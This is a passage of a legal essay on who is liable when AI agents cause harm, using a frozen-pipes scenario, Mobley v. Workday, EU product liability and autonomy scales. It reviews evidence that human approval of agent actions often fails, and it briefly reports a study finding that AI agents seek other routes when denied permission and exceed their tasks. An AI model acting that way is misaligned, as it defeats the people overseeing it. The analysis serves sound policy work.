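Several of these parties could each have saved the pipes on their own. The control test does not help a court choose among them, because it applies to one hirer at a time. Whether the neighbour sues the management firm or the developer, a court can find that the defendant had the right to control the AI agent. The economic-reality test does not help either, because the AI agent has no business of its own whichever company he sues.

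In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) consider an AI agent that one company trains, another adapts, a third sells and a customer deploys. They report a suggestion that who counts as the employer should depend on circumstances. Courts might treat the developer as the employer while AI agents are new and customers know little about them, and the customer as the employer later. In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, Shrestha proposes weighing whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the AI's decision, and would let a court hold both or neither liable.

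Asking who could direct or prevent the step that caused the harm is more useful than ranking the parties by their general influence. Courts ask roughly the same question when two businesses share a human worker. A general ranking could give the wrong answer in a particular case. The model company had enormous influence on everything the AI agent did, but it had probably never heard of the building.

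### Borrowed workers, staffing agencies and franchises

When one employer lends a worker to another, the borrowed-servant rule determines which employer is vicariously liable for the worker's carelessness. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), the oil company supplied a winch and its operator to a stevedore who was loading a ship. The operator was supposed to raise and lower the cargo when the stevedore's foreman signalled, but he lowered one load too early and injured a man in the hold. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the operator was still Standard Oil's servant, because following the foreman's signals about when to act did not put him under the stevedore's command.

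A tenant who reports a leak is like the foreman giving a signal. She prompts the AI agent to start work but has no authority over how it does the work, so the rule would not make her the employer. The management firm, by contrast, wrote the system prompt and gave the AI agent control of the boiler, so a court could find that the firm had borrowed the agent for decisions about heating. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* accepts that a worker may be the borrower's servant for some acts and the lender's for others. If the pipes had frozen because of the developer's faulty overnight update, the developer would be the better choice of employer. However, courts usually start by assuming that the lender is still the employer, so a deployer that left every setting unchanged could fairly argue that it never took control of the agent.

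A staffing agency recruits and pays workers, and its client directs their daily work. The client is often liable for mistakes made under its direction, while the agency is liable for its own carelessness if it sends someone it should have known was unfit. If the developer of an AI agent is treated like the agency and the deployer like the client, the deployer would usually be liable for everyday mistakes. The developer would be liable if, for example, it supplied an agent for heating work after tests had shown that the agent ignored temperature limits. The comparison is weaker if the developer also monitors the agent and handles difficult requests itself, since staffing agencies seldom supervise on site.

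A court can also hold two employers liable for the same act, as the English Court of Appeal did in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005). A labour supplier had provided a fitter and his mate to a subcontractor installing air conditioning in a factory. The mate crawled through ducting and broke part of the sprinkler system, flooding the factory. The supplier's fitter and the subcontractor's supervisor were both there and could have stopped him. The court held both companies vicariously liable and divided the loss equally. The case is the best comparison for an AI agent that the developer hosts and monitors while the deployer sets its instructions and permissions. It is a poor reason to hold the company that supplied the model liable as well, because that company had nobody in a position to intervene.

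Developers' best argument for escaping liability comes from franchising law. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a teenage employee of a franchised restaurant sued both Domino's and the franchisee, alleging that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. Domino's had detailed standards for how its restaurants prepared and delivered food, but the franchisee hired, supervised and disciplined the staff. The California Supreme Court ruled for Domino's, four to three. It held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it goes beyond setting standards to protect its brand and keeps or takes on a general right to control matters such as hiring, direction, supervision, discipline and dismissal.

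A model developer's usage policy resembles those standards. It might forbid every customer to use the model for fraud, but it does not specify how the management firm's AI agent should deal with a leak. Under *Patterson*, the deployer would be liable and the developer would not. The developer has a weaker defense if it can change the agent's instructions, read its logs and suspend it during a job, because those powers are closer to the franchisee's control over its staff than to a franchisor's pizza recipe.

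### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit about hiring software has raised the possibility that a supplier of AI is a legal agent of its customers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every one rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

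In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Mobley alleged, among other things, that he was rejected less than an hour after applying for a job at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. But the federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination all define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers cannot avoid liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and in July 2024 she let the case proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

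The judge in the Workday case distinguished the company's software, which allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. Seyfarth notes that the judge rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and did not decide whether it was an "indirect employer". She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged some groups, whether or not anyone intended it to.

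In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday's tools processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and that Workday asked in March to appeal before trial. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that on June 22 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says its software looks only at qualifications. The litigation has not yet established whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

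The defendant in the 2024 ruling was Workday, a company that can consent to act for its customers and pay damages. The ruling is therefore compatible with comment e, under which a program cannot be a legal agent. However, it is easy to misread as a decision about software. Frankfurt Kurnit, for example, describes the court as reasoning that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent.

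The ruling is also of limited use to accident victims. Mobley needed Workday to be a legal agent because the statutes apply to employers and their agents. The neighbour can already sue the developer for its own negligence, whatever the developer's relationship with the management firm. The supplier's status could help in a claim against the deployer. A company can be a legal agent without being under enough control to count as an employee, and a principal can be liable for a non-employee agent's misstatement made with apparent authority. If a supplier runs an airline's message service and carelessly gives a passenger a wrong answer about nuts, the passenger could argue that the supplier was speaking for the airline, and a court could accept that argument without treating the program as a person.

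Chang would decide whether a supplier is a legal agent by how much of the decision the customer handed over to it. A supplier is an agent if its software rejects applicants before anyone reads their files, or if recruiters almost never override its recommendations. A company that only publishes a model for others to run is not an agent, because nobody has delegated anything to it. On this approach, a developer that hosted the repairs service and let its software decide about the heating could be the management firm's legal agent, but one that sold the firm a program and left the firm to run it probably could not.

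Chang has more difficulty with control, since an employer usually cannot inspect the rules that Workday's software applies. Chang answers that the employer can still cancel the contract, reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. But customers of nearly every online service can cancel, and many can change the settings. If those powers are enough, the control requirement excludes hardly anyone, and the test depends entirely on how much the employer delegates. California's 2025 employment regulations come close to accepting this. They define an agent to include anyone who acts on an employer's behalf to perform a function the employer traditionally exercises, even through an automated system.

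### Product liability

Product liability law starts with the maker of the AI agent, so it tends to hold the developer liable where the rules for shared workers would hold the deployer liable. Weil and colleagues expect it to leave many gaps in the United States. It applies there only to commercial sellers of products, and a supplier may be able to avoid it by presenting its AI agent as a service. Claims about defective design also depend on whether the design was reasonable, which can make them almost as hard to prove as negligence.

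The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, which could include the company that developed the underlying model, can also be liable.

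Suppose the block of flats is in Lyon. Under the law there, a manufacturer is liable without fault if its product is defective and causes certain kinds of damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An AI agent that responds to one leaking radiator by freezing a whole building is probably defective, unless the management firm used it in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen.

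Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that a defect arose after they sold the product. The directive restricts this defence while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example because it can still supply updates. A developer that changes its AI agent every month could therefore be liable for a defect that a later update introduced, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The management firm would become a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the product outside the developer's control. Writing a system prompt in the field provided for it probably would not count as a substantial modification, though courts have not yet decided this.

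The directive also makes the neighbour's claim easier to prove. Once he has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour may need to show only that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. Cheong and colleagues cite the directive as a model for AI agents because it combines strict liability with help for people who cannot see inside the product.

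The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files, so it could help the neighbour and the airline passenger. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not support a claim like that of the businessman who turned away another sponsor for Davos. It also does not help a victim whose only complaint is that the deployer gave a non-defective product too much power. But if a defect and the deployer's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the developer owes the victim the full amount and must then try to recover part of it from the deployer.

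### What self-driving cars can teach

British law on self-driving cars shifts responsibility away from the human driver. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most offences arising from how the car drives itself, but that person must still take over when the car issues a proper request. A company must vouch for the car's driving before the government authorises the car, and a regulator can penalise that company if the car drives badly.

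*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which the think tank Interface produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes a similar shift for AI agents, moving liability from users towards developers as the agents become more autonomous and users have less control. It also proposes specialised insurance that would pay victims promptly and leave insurers to recover the money from the responsible company.

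The comparison fits a user such as the tenant, who resembles a passenger, but it fits the management firm poorly. Interface divides the parties into developers, including everyone who shapes the AI agent's functions, and users, with no separate category for deployers. A firm that connects an AI agent to a boiler makes a choice that no motorist makes, because a car comes with its brakes and steering already connected, in a combination the government has authorised. Treating the firm as a user would excuse it exactly when it had given the agent the most autonomy. Treating it as a developer would be fairer, but would not settle how it should share the loss with the company that wrote the software.

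Interface recognises part of this problem. It warns that people might deploy very autonomous AI agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability, and it notes that no authority approves AI agents as safe before people use them. The insurance rule would be easier to adopt than the shift in liability. Under that rule, the neighbour could repair his floor while the companies and their insurers argued about who was at fault. But the law requires motorists to buy insurance, and the rule would not help the neighbour if the deployer had none.

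### AI agents that engage other AI agents

An AI agent can start copies of itself or pass part of a job to an AI agent that another company runs. Copies raise no new legal question if the same companies control them. When another company runs the second AI agent, the closest rules are those on subagents, whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The legal agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

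Suppose the repairs agent, before shutting off the heating, queries another company's forecasting agent about whether the pipes will be safe overnight and receives a careless, incorrect assurance that they will. Neither program can appoint a subagent or become one, so a court would have to apply the rules to the companies. If the developer had chosen the forecasting service and built it into its product, it would resemble a legal agent who had appointed a subagent, and would be liable to the management firm for the mistake. If the firm had connected the service itself, the developer and the forecasting company would be more like two contractors on one building site, and neither would be liable for the other's mistakes. A company that sells the same forecasts to anyone who asks may be an ordinary supplier rather than a legal agent.

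These rules determine how the companies divide liability among themselves. They should not make the neighbour's claim harder. If a court has accepted that the management firm is liable for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, the firm should not escape liability because the agent took bad advice from outside. Similarly, if a caretaker asks a passer-by about the weather and carelessly relies on the answer, the employer is still liable.

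Finding the right companies may be harder than applying the liability rules to them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI agents from several companies, and the home network ends up connecting through a defence contractor's network. Three months later, some of the programs no longer exist and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection. They argue that the law must be able to tie every act to a human principal. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people, with a digital certificate for each of its acts. An injured person could use the certificate to identify which company to sue, but the company might not have the money to pay damages.

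Interface points out that responsibility also becomes more diffuse when AI agents with different developers and users interact or pass tasks to one another. The same problem can arise with a single agent if the developer and deployer each assume the other is watching the alerts. Their contract should name the company that must act on them.

### Sharing a $200,000 loss

Suppose the flood causes $200,000 of damage. A jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the management firm for giving the AI agent control of the building's heating, and 30 percent to the developer for leaving out a minimum temperature. It assigns the remaining 10 percent to the tenant, who saw a frost warning and told the AI agent to ignore it. Each share is based on what that person or company did. Giving the AI agent a share would be pointless because it could not pay.

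Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole award from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then claim contribution from the others. The neighbour chooses the management firm, which is local and insured. The firm pays $200,000 and asks the developer for its $60,000 share, but their contract caps the developer's total liability to the firm at a year's fees, or $24,000. The tenant pays her $20,000 share, and the firm bears the remaining $156,000.

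| | Management firm | Developer | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Loss divided by fault | $120,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Neighbour collects from the firm, and the cap applies | $156,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| The same, but the tenant cannot pay | $176,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Neighbour collects from the developer | $120,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |

The cap costs the firm $36,000, but only because the neighbour sued the firm. He never signed the contract, so it does not limit what he can collect from the developer. If he had collected everything from the developer, the developer would have recovered $120,000 from the firm and $20,000 from the tenant, and would have borne its full share. The result also depends on state law, because many American states have restricted joint liability. Where each wrongdoer owes only its own share, the neighbour would have to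 pursue all three and would lose $20,000 if the tenant could not pay.

A liability cap based on fees makes little sense for an AI agent that can cause losses far larger than its fees. The firm could ask for an exception for injuries and damage to outsiders, or for a cap that matches the developer's insurance. In this example, a cap of $60,000 would have been enough. The firm could also ask for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for certain claims. Chang points out that Workday, which has more than ten thousand customers, already negotiates indemnities with them. He argues that contracts can redistribute the cost after a court has held a supplier liable.

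Frankfurt Kurnit expects suppliers to seek protection too, by disclaiming liability, limiting damages and requiring human oversight as a condition of the contract. The management firm should take the oversight condition seriously. If it promises that a person will approve every change to the heating and then lets the AI agent act alone, the developer may refuse to honour its indemnity, and the neighbour's lawyers will have written evidence that the firm knew what precaution to take. Baker McKenzie advises companies throughout the supply chain to document who is responsible for what, because defendants can still argue about comparative fault under California's ban on the autonomy defence.

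Small deployers may be unable to change a large supplier's terms, and an indemnity from a small supplier may be worth little. In either case the deployer needs its own insurance. It should check that its liability policy does not exclude harm caused by AI, because insurers can now add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business policies. It should also check the policy's limit. The firm in this example needs cover for the whole $200,000, not just its 60 percent share, because the neighbour can demand the full amount from it.

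Insurers have a particular reason to be cautious about AI agents: Weil and colleagues warn that if only a few companies develop the leading models, many products could fail together. A faulty model update could shut off the heating in thousands of buildings on the same freezing night, whereas a careless caretaker floods only one. They favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and premiums that reward safety standards and certification. Neither would solve the problem with the developer's contract, because after paying the neighbour, the management firm's insurer can usually claim from the developer only the $24,000 that the firm itself could have claimed.

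## Deciding how much autonomy to give an AI agent

The main objection to using the control test for AI agents is that a company liable only for the workers it controls can reduce its liability by controlling them less. The management firm could drop its approval step, stop reading the logs and give its AI agent no instruction except to keep the tenants happy. These changes would help its lawyers argue that the AI agent resembled an independent contractor, but would also make another flood more likely.

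Where courts count an unused right to control, a firm gains nothing by failing to require approval that it could have required. But the firm can still give up the right, for example by choosing a product whose settings only the developer can change. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, noticed the same loophole for human workers. If courts look at the control the parties agreed on rather than the control the hirer could have exercised, a hirer can avoid liability by agreeing not to control the worker.

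### Why it matters that the worker cannot pay

Sykes compares a rule that makes only the worker pay with vicarious liability, under which the victim can collect from the worker or the hirer. If the worker can pay any judgment and the two can easily agree on who will bear the cost, the choice of rule makes little difference. For example, a delivery company that had to pay could require its courier to reimburse it, and a courier who had to pay could ask for higher wages.

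The rule matters much more when the worker has little money. A courier with $2,000 in savings loses about as much from a $200,000 accident as from a $2,000 one, so the threat of damages gives him too little reason to buy new brakes. The company also saves by using him, because an insured courier would charge more to cover his premiums. The price of a delivery then leaves out part of the harm deliveries cause, so customers buy more of them than they would at the full price.

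Sykes's best example is *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.* (1965). A service station operator poured gasoline into a hot carburettor, the can caught fire, and he threw it onto the plaintiff, severely burning him. The operator was the station's eleventh in less than seven years, and he filed for bankruptcy about eight months after the accident. Cities Service owned the land, the building and the main equipment. At various times it cut his rent to a dollar a month and guaranteed his earnings. The court still held that he was an independent contractor, because he ran the station from day to day. Sykes points out that paying him a salary might have made him an employee, whereas leasing him the station let the company keep a barely profitable site open without paying for its accidents.

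*Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) argues that a rule holding firms liable for employees but not contractors discourages firms from controlling workers, even when control is an efficient way to prevent accidents. The rule also rewards firms for hiring contractors who cannot pay damages.

An AI agent, which owns nothing, would be an extreme case of such a contractor. A courier might refuse dangerous work or demand more money for it, but an AI agent would do neither. Van Loo found that courts treat monitoring technology as evidence of control. This makes the loophole less reliable, but it also gives a cautious firm a reason to monitor less.

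Sykes would not make every hirer liable. If a customer slips while buying groceries in a rural shop that also sells some gasoline, making the oil company pay would be wasteful, because it would have to investigate and negotiate with every shop it supplied. A company that supplies a language model to thousands of businesses could make a similar argument about a building it has never heard of. The argument is much weaker for a deployer. Sykes finds vicarious liability works best when the hirer can easily observe the worker's precautions, and a deployer can usually read its AI agent's log and change the agent's permissions easily.

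### An example with 10,000 payments

Suppose a company's AI agent makes 10,000 payments a year. It gets 0.2 percent of them wrong, and each error costs someone outside the company $5,000. Having a person review a payment costs $4 and reduces the error rate to 0.05 percent. Assume the company would be liable if a careless clerk had made the same errors, and that no contract settles who bears the loss.

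Without review, the AI agent makes 20 errors a year, which cost $100,000. Reviewing every payment costs $40,000 and leaves five errors, which cost $25,000, for a total of $65,000. The company can lower this total if it knows which payments are risky, such as those to new bank accounts. If the riskiest tenth accounts for 80 percent of the expected harm, reviewing only those payments costs $4,000 and reduces their expected harm from $80,000 to $20,000. Errors in the other payments still cost $20,000, so the total is $44,000.

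The table compares each policy's cost to society with its cost to the company. The third column assumes that a court would treat any human review as control over the AI agent and would excuse a company that reviewed nothing.

| Policy | Cost to society | Cost to the company if lack of control excuses it | Cost to the company if it always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
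| Review everything | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Review the riskiest tenth | $44,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |

If the company can avoid liability by showing that it lacked control, it will review nothing, which is the worst policy for everyone else. If it always has to pay for the harm, it will review the riskiest tenth of payments, and courts won't have to decide how much review was reasonable. A law requiring a person to approve every payment would be worse than always holding the company liable, because reviewing the other 9,000 payments would cost $36,000 and prevent only $15,000 of harm.

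Even if the company escaped vicarious liability, victims could still sue it for its own negligence, including negligent use of any control it retained. In California, it could not defend itself by arguing that the AI agent had caused the harm autonomously. If victims recovered half their losses through negligence claims, reviewing nothing would cost the company $50,000, and it would prefer to review the riskiest tenth. If they recovered only a third, reviewing nothing would cost about $33,000, and the company would choose to do that. Negligence claims therefore solve the problem only if victims win them fairly often, and the company holds most of the evidence victims need.

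Making the company liable every time does not work if the company cannot pay either. Suppose it has $20,000 in assets and no insurance. Even if it reviewed the riskiest tenth, it could expect eight errors a year, costing $40,000, and would probably go bankrupt, so it has little reason to spend $4,000 on reviewers. A legislature that made deployers liable for their AI agents would also need to consider requiring insurance.

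### Scales of autonomy

Naming the levels of autonomy makes it easier to decide how much to supervise an AI agent. Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Two recent scales for AI agents have five levels each. Interface, which would move liability from users to developers as autonomy rises, bases its levels on the range of tasks the agent handles, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role. The table applies those roles to the leaking radiator. The two scales match only approximately because they measure slightly different things.

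| Level | User's role in Feng and colleagues | What might happen to the radiator | Who is liable in Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work and asks for help | The building manager decides what to do and asks the AI agent to find a plumber | Mostly the user |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work and can take over | The AI agent drafts a plan, and the manager edits it and handles the boiler | Mostly the user |
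| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice and preferences | The AI agent plans the repair and asks which flats must stay warm | Liability starts to move to the developer |
| 4 | Approver, who answers when the AI agent is stuck or faces a specified risk | The AI agent books a plumber and asks before it touches the boiler | Liability continues to move |
| 5 | Observer, who can only monitor | The AI agent shuts off the heating and the manager reads about it in the morning | Mostly the developer |

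Interface is inconsistent about who is liable at level 3. In its summary, liability starts to shift away from the user at that level, but in its main text the user remains liable. A court would need a clearer line if it determined who pays for damage.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the software's capabilities. They show that the same model, with the same tools and the same request, could work at any of the five levels. This weakens the argument that a deployer should be excused because its AI agent was highly autonomous. If the management firm could have chosen level 4 but chose level 5, the lack of supervision was its decision.

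The developer also helps decide how much autonomy an agent has, since it chooses which levels a product offers. Interface argues that stricter liability at level 5 would encourage developers to offer level 3 or 4 products in which, for example, the user approves financial transactions. That is a good reason to make the developer liable, but the deployer can still be liable too.

An AI agent can be highly autonomous without being dangerous. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice. The first has more autonomy, but the second could do far more damage with a single mistake. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. Such a certificate might be useful to an insurer, but the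 insurer would also need to know what the deployer had connected the agent to.

The larger difficulty is that a single AI agent can operate at several levels of autonomy. The management firm might let its agent email tenants at level 5 but control the boiler only at level 1. One level for the whole product would hide this difference, so it is better to assign a level to each type of act.

### How carefully people supervise AI agents

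The payments example assumes that human reviewers catch three quarters of the errors. The best recent data, which come from coding agents, suggest that people often catch far fewer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked for approval of each action unless they changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the software more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

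Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble, though they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic warns that legally requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is convincing for software, which a user can test before releasing, but less so for a boiler that an AI agent controls while everyone is asleep. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions customers' AI agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean far fewer approvals.

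Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

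The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the result. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who approved actions as they came up let through 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or about 40 percent. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them each time.

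These results would change the payments example considerably. The table uses the catch rates from both experiments, although wrong payments may be easier or harder to spot than dangerous commands. Reviewing no payments still costs $100,000.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent (the original assumption) | $65,000 | $44,000 |
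| 60 percent (participants in the overreach experiment) | $80,000 | $56,000 |
| 13.6 percent (all the paid testers) | $126,400 | $93,120 |
| 5 percent (the testers after 50 or more prompts) | $135,000 | $100,000 |

Reviewing every payment is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 40 percent of the errors. Reviewing the riskiest tenth is worthwhile if they catch more than 5 percent, and reviewers are also less likely to tire when they see a tenth as many payments. An automated check that cost ten cents a payment and caught 89 percent of the errors would reduce the total cost to $12,000, plus the cost of any correct payments it blocked. Replacing the reviewers with such a check would make a company far safer, but a court that treated human approval as the main sign of control would find that the company had less control than before.

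A long record of approvals is weak evidence that anyone trusted an AI agent or checked its work, partly because of the approval prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time.

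People seem to be more careful when they review a whole plan. In Anthropic's August data, Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Even so, the building manager is more likely to notice "no heating in 40 flats until morning" in a plan than to work out that effect from a command sent to a valve.

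### Yao's Reasonable Agent standard

Yao would make developers build supervision into their products. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer takes reasonable care if its AI agent has certain safeguards. The first requires the AI agent to describe any high-risk act it plans and wait for a person to approve it. Yao counts an act as high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent would have had to wait until he woke up before agreeing to the Davos sponsorship.

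The AI agent must also indicate how certain it is and where its information came from. The airline's AI agent, for instance, would have had to tell the passenger that it had not checked whether the crew would serve nuts. Yao's own example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. If a program presents invented cases as though it had retrieved them from a database, Yao thinks its developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the program labels them as unverified and the lawyers file them anyway, the lawyers are mainly at fault.

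During a long task, the AI agent must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. For example, its permissions might expire after a day, or it might have to stop after a set number of actions. Yao notes that a single permission at the start is a weak safeguard for an agent that runs for weeks. The last safeguard is the tamper-evident log that Yao would have courts rely on.

This standard lets a court see whether a product has these features without evaluating the statistics of a language model. But the features may not work. A developer could comply by adding a confirmation box that users click without reading, as the paid testers mostly did. A court should also ask what information the box showed the user, how many boxes came before it, and how often users noticed dangerous requests that the developer had planted as a test.

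Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirming, that warnings about uncertainty may overwhelm them, and that checks during a task may encourage people to bypass the checks. The broad definition of high-risk acts makes these problems worse. Booking a plumber affects a third party and creates a contract, so the management firm's AI agent would have to ask about every booking. The building manager might click "yes" to hundreds of plumbers before the request about the boiler appeared. Waiting for confirmation can also cause damage, since the radiator keeps leaking while the manager sleeps.

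Read literally, the approval requirement also favours people over better automated checks. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, but their approval would have satisfied a rule requiring human confirmation, while the automated check would not have. Yao allows automated evaluators among the checks during a task. It would be sensible to allow them before high-risk acts too, if the developer can show that they catch more errors than people do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

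Yao would give some weight to a user's decision to switch on an autonomous mode. If the user understood the risk and made a specific choice, that could increase the user's share of the blame, but it would not excuse a product that publishes false accusations without a further check. However, since August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code on most individual and team plans have started by default in the mode that uses the automated check. Someone who never opened the settings has hardly made an informed and specific choice, so a developer that selects the default should remain responsible for it.

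### A procedure for each type of act

To apply this evidence, a deployer can list everything its AI agent is able to do and decide separately about each type of act. It should first consider whether anyone could undo the act, and for how long. The management firm can cancel a plumber until he sets out, and it has a few hours to restart a boiler before the pipes freeze. Sometimes the firm can make an act easier to reverse, for example by holding payments for a day. Reversibility is not a factor in any of the worker tests. The idea comes from engineering, where *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting acts by reversibility and impact. Under its method, the software blocks the most dangerous acts, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

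Next, the deployer should ask who else the act could hurt. A firm may risk its own money, but a neighbour whose floor could be damaged has not agreed to that risk. The worker tests mainly cover the relationship between hirer and worker, with little about the victim. This criterion comes from the law of negligence, as does the size of the possible loss, which the deployer should estimate for a bad outcome as well as an average one. The deployer should also consider repetition, because an AI agent that misreads one bank account may quickly misread a thousand.

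The deployer then needs to know whether anyone would detect an error in time. The control test helps somewhat, because it covers supervision and whether the hirer knows enough to direct or check the work, but it does not measure whether supervision succeeds. The deployer can test this by planting false requests among the real ones and counting how many its staff catch. If they catch very few, another approval step will mostly add delay, and the deployer should use an automated check or a fixed limit, or withhold the permission.

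The last question is who could pay if everything went wrong. The economic-reality and ABC tests partly address this by including whether a worker has an independent business, but such a business can still have no money. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a federal appeals court took a more direct approach, holding that a hirer could be liable because its insolvent contractor lacked the insurance usual in the trade. Sykes, discussing the case, objects that a whole trade might find it profitable to use uninsured contractors. The same problem could arise if every supplier of AI agents capped its liability at a year's fees. A deployer should therefore compare its insurance with the worst plausible loss, whatever its competitors do.

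The table applies the first four questions to the management firm's AI agent.

| Act | Can anyone undo it? | Who else could it hurt, and how badly? | Would anyone notice an error in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a tenant about an appointment | Usually, with a correction | The tenant, who may waste a morning | Yes, the tenant or the plumber | Let the AI agent act alone |
| Book a plumber for up to $300 | Yes, until he sets out | Hardly anyone outside the firm | Yes, when the invoice arrives | Let it act alone, with a spending limit |
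| Turn off the heating in one flat | Yes, for a few hours in frost | The tenant and the flats below, for thousands of dollars | Only if an alarm reaches somebody | Let it act alone, with a minimum temperature and a staffed alarm |
| Refund a deposit to a new bank account | Seldom, once the money has gone | The tenant, for perhaps $5,000 | Yes, if somebody phones the tenant first | Hold the payment until a named person has called |
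| Turn off the heating in the whole building | Yes, for a few hours in frost | Every resident, for $200,000 or more | Not reliably at night | Block it, and let only a person do it |

The firm's insurance could override any of these decisions. If the policy excludes damage that AI causes, the firm should not let the AI agent control the heating in even one flat until the firm has bought cover for that damage.

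Of the five acts, only the refund should require human approval. It is serious enough to justify a phone call, refunds are rare enough for staff to stay alert, and the call gives them a real chance of finding the error. For the boiler, a fixed limit is cheaper and more reliable. The firm should set that limit in the heating system, not just in the AI agent's instructions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, AI agents look for another route when someone denies them permission, and they can do more than the task requires without exceeding their permissions.

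The firm should repeat the exercise when the developer changes the model or adds a tool, and keep the results. Those records would help it answer a claim that it had supervised the agent carelessly. They should not excuse it from vicarious liability if a court or legislature has decided to treat the agent like an employee, because other people still suffered $40,000 of harm under even the best policy in the payments example.

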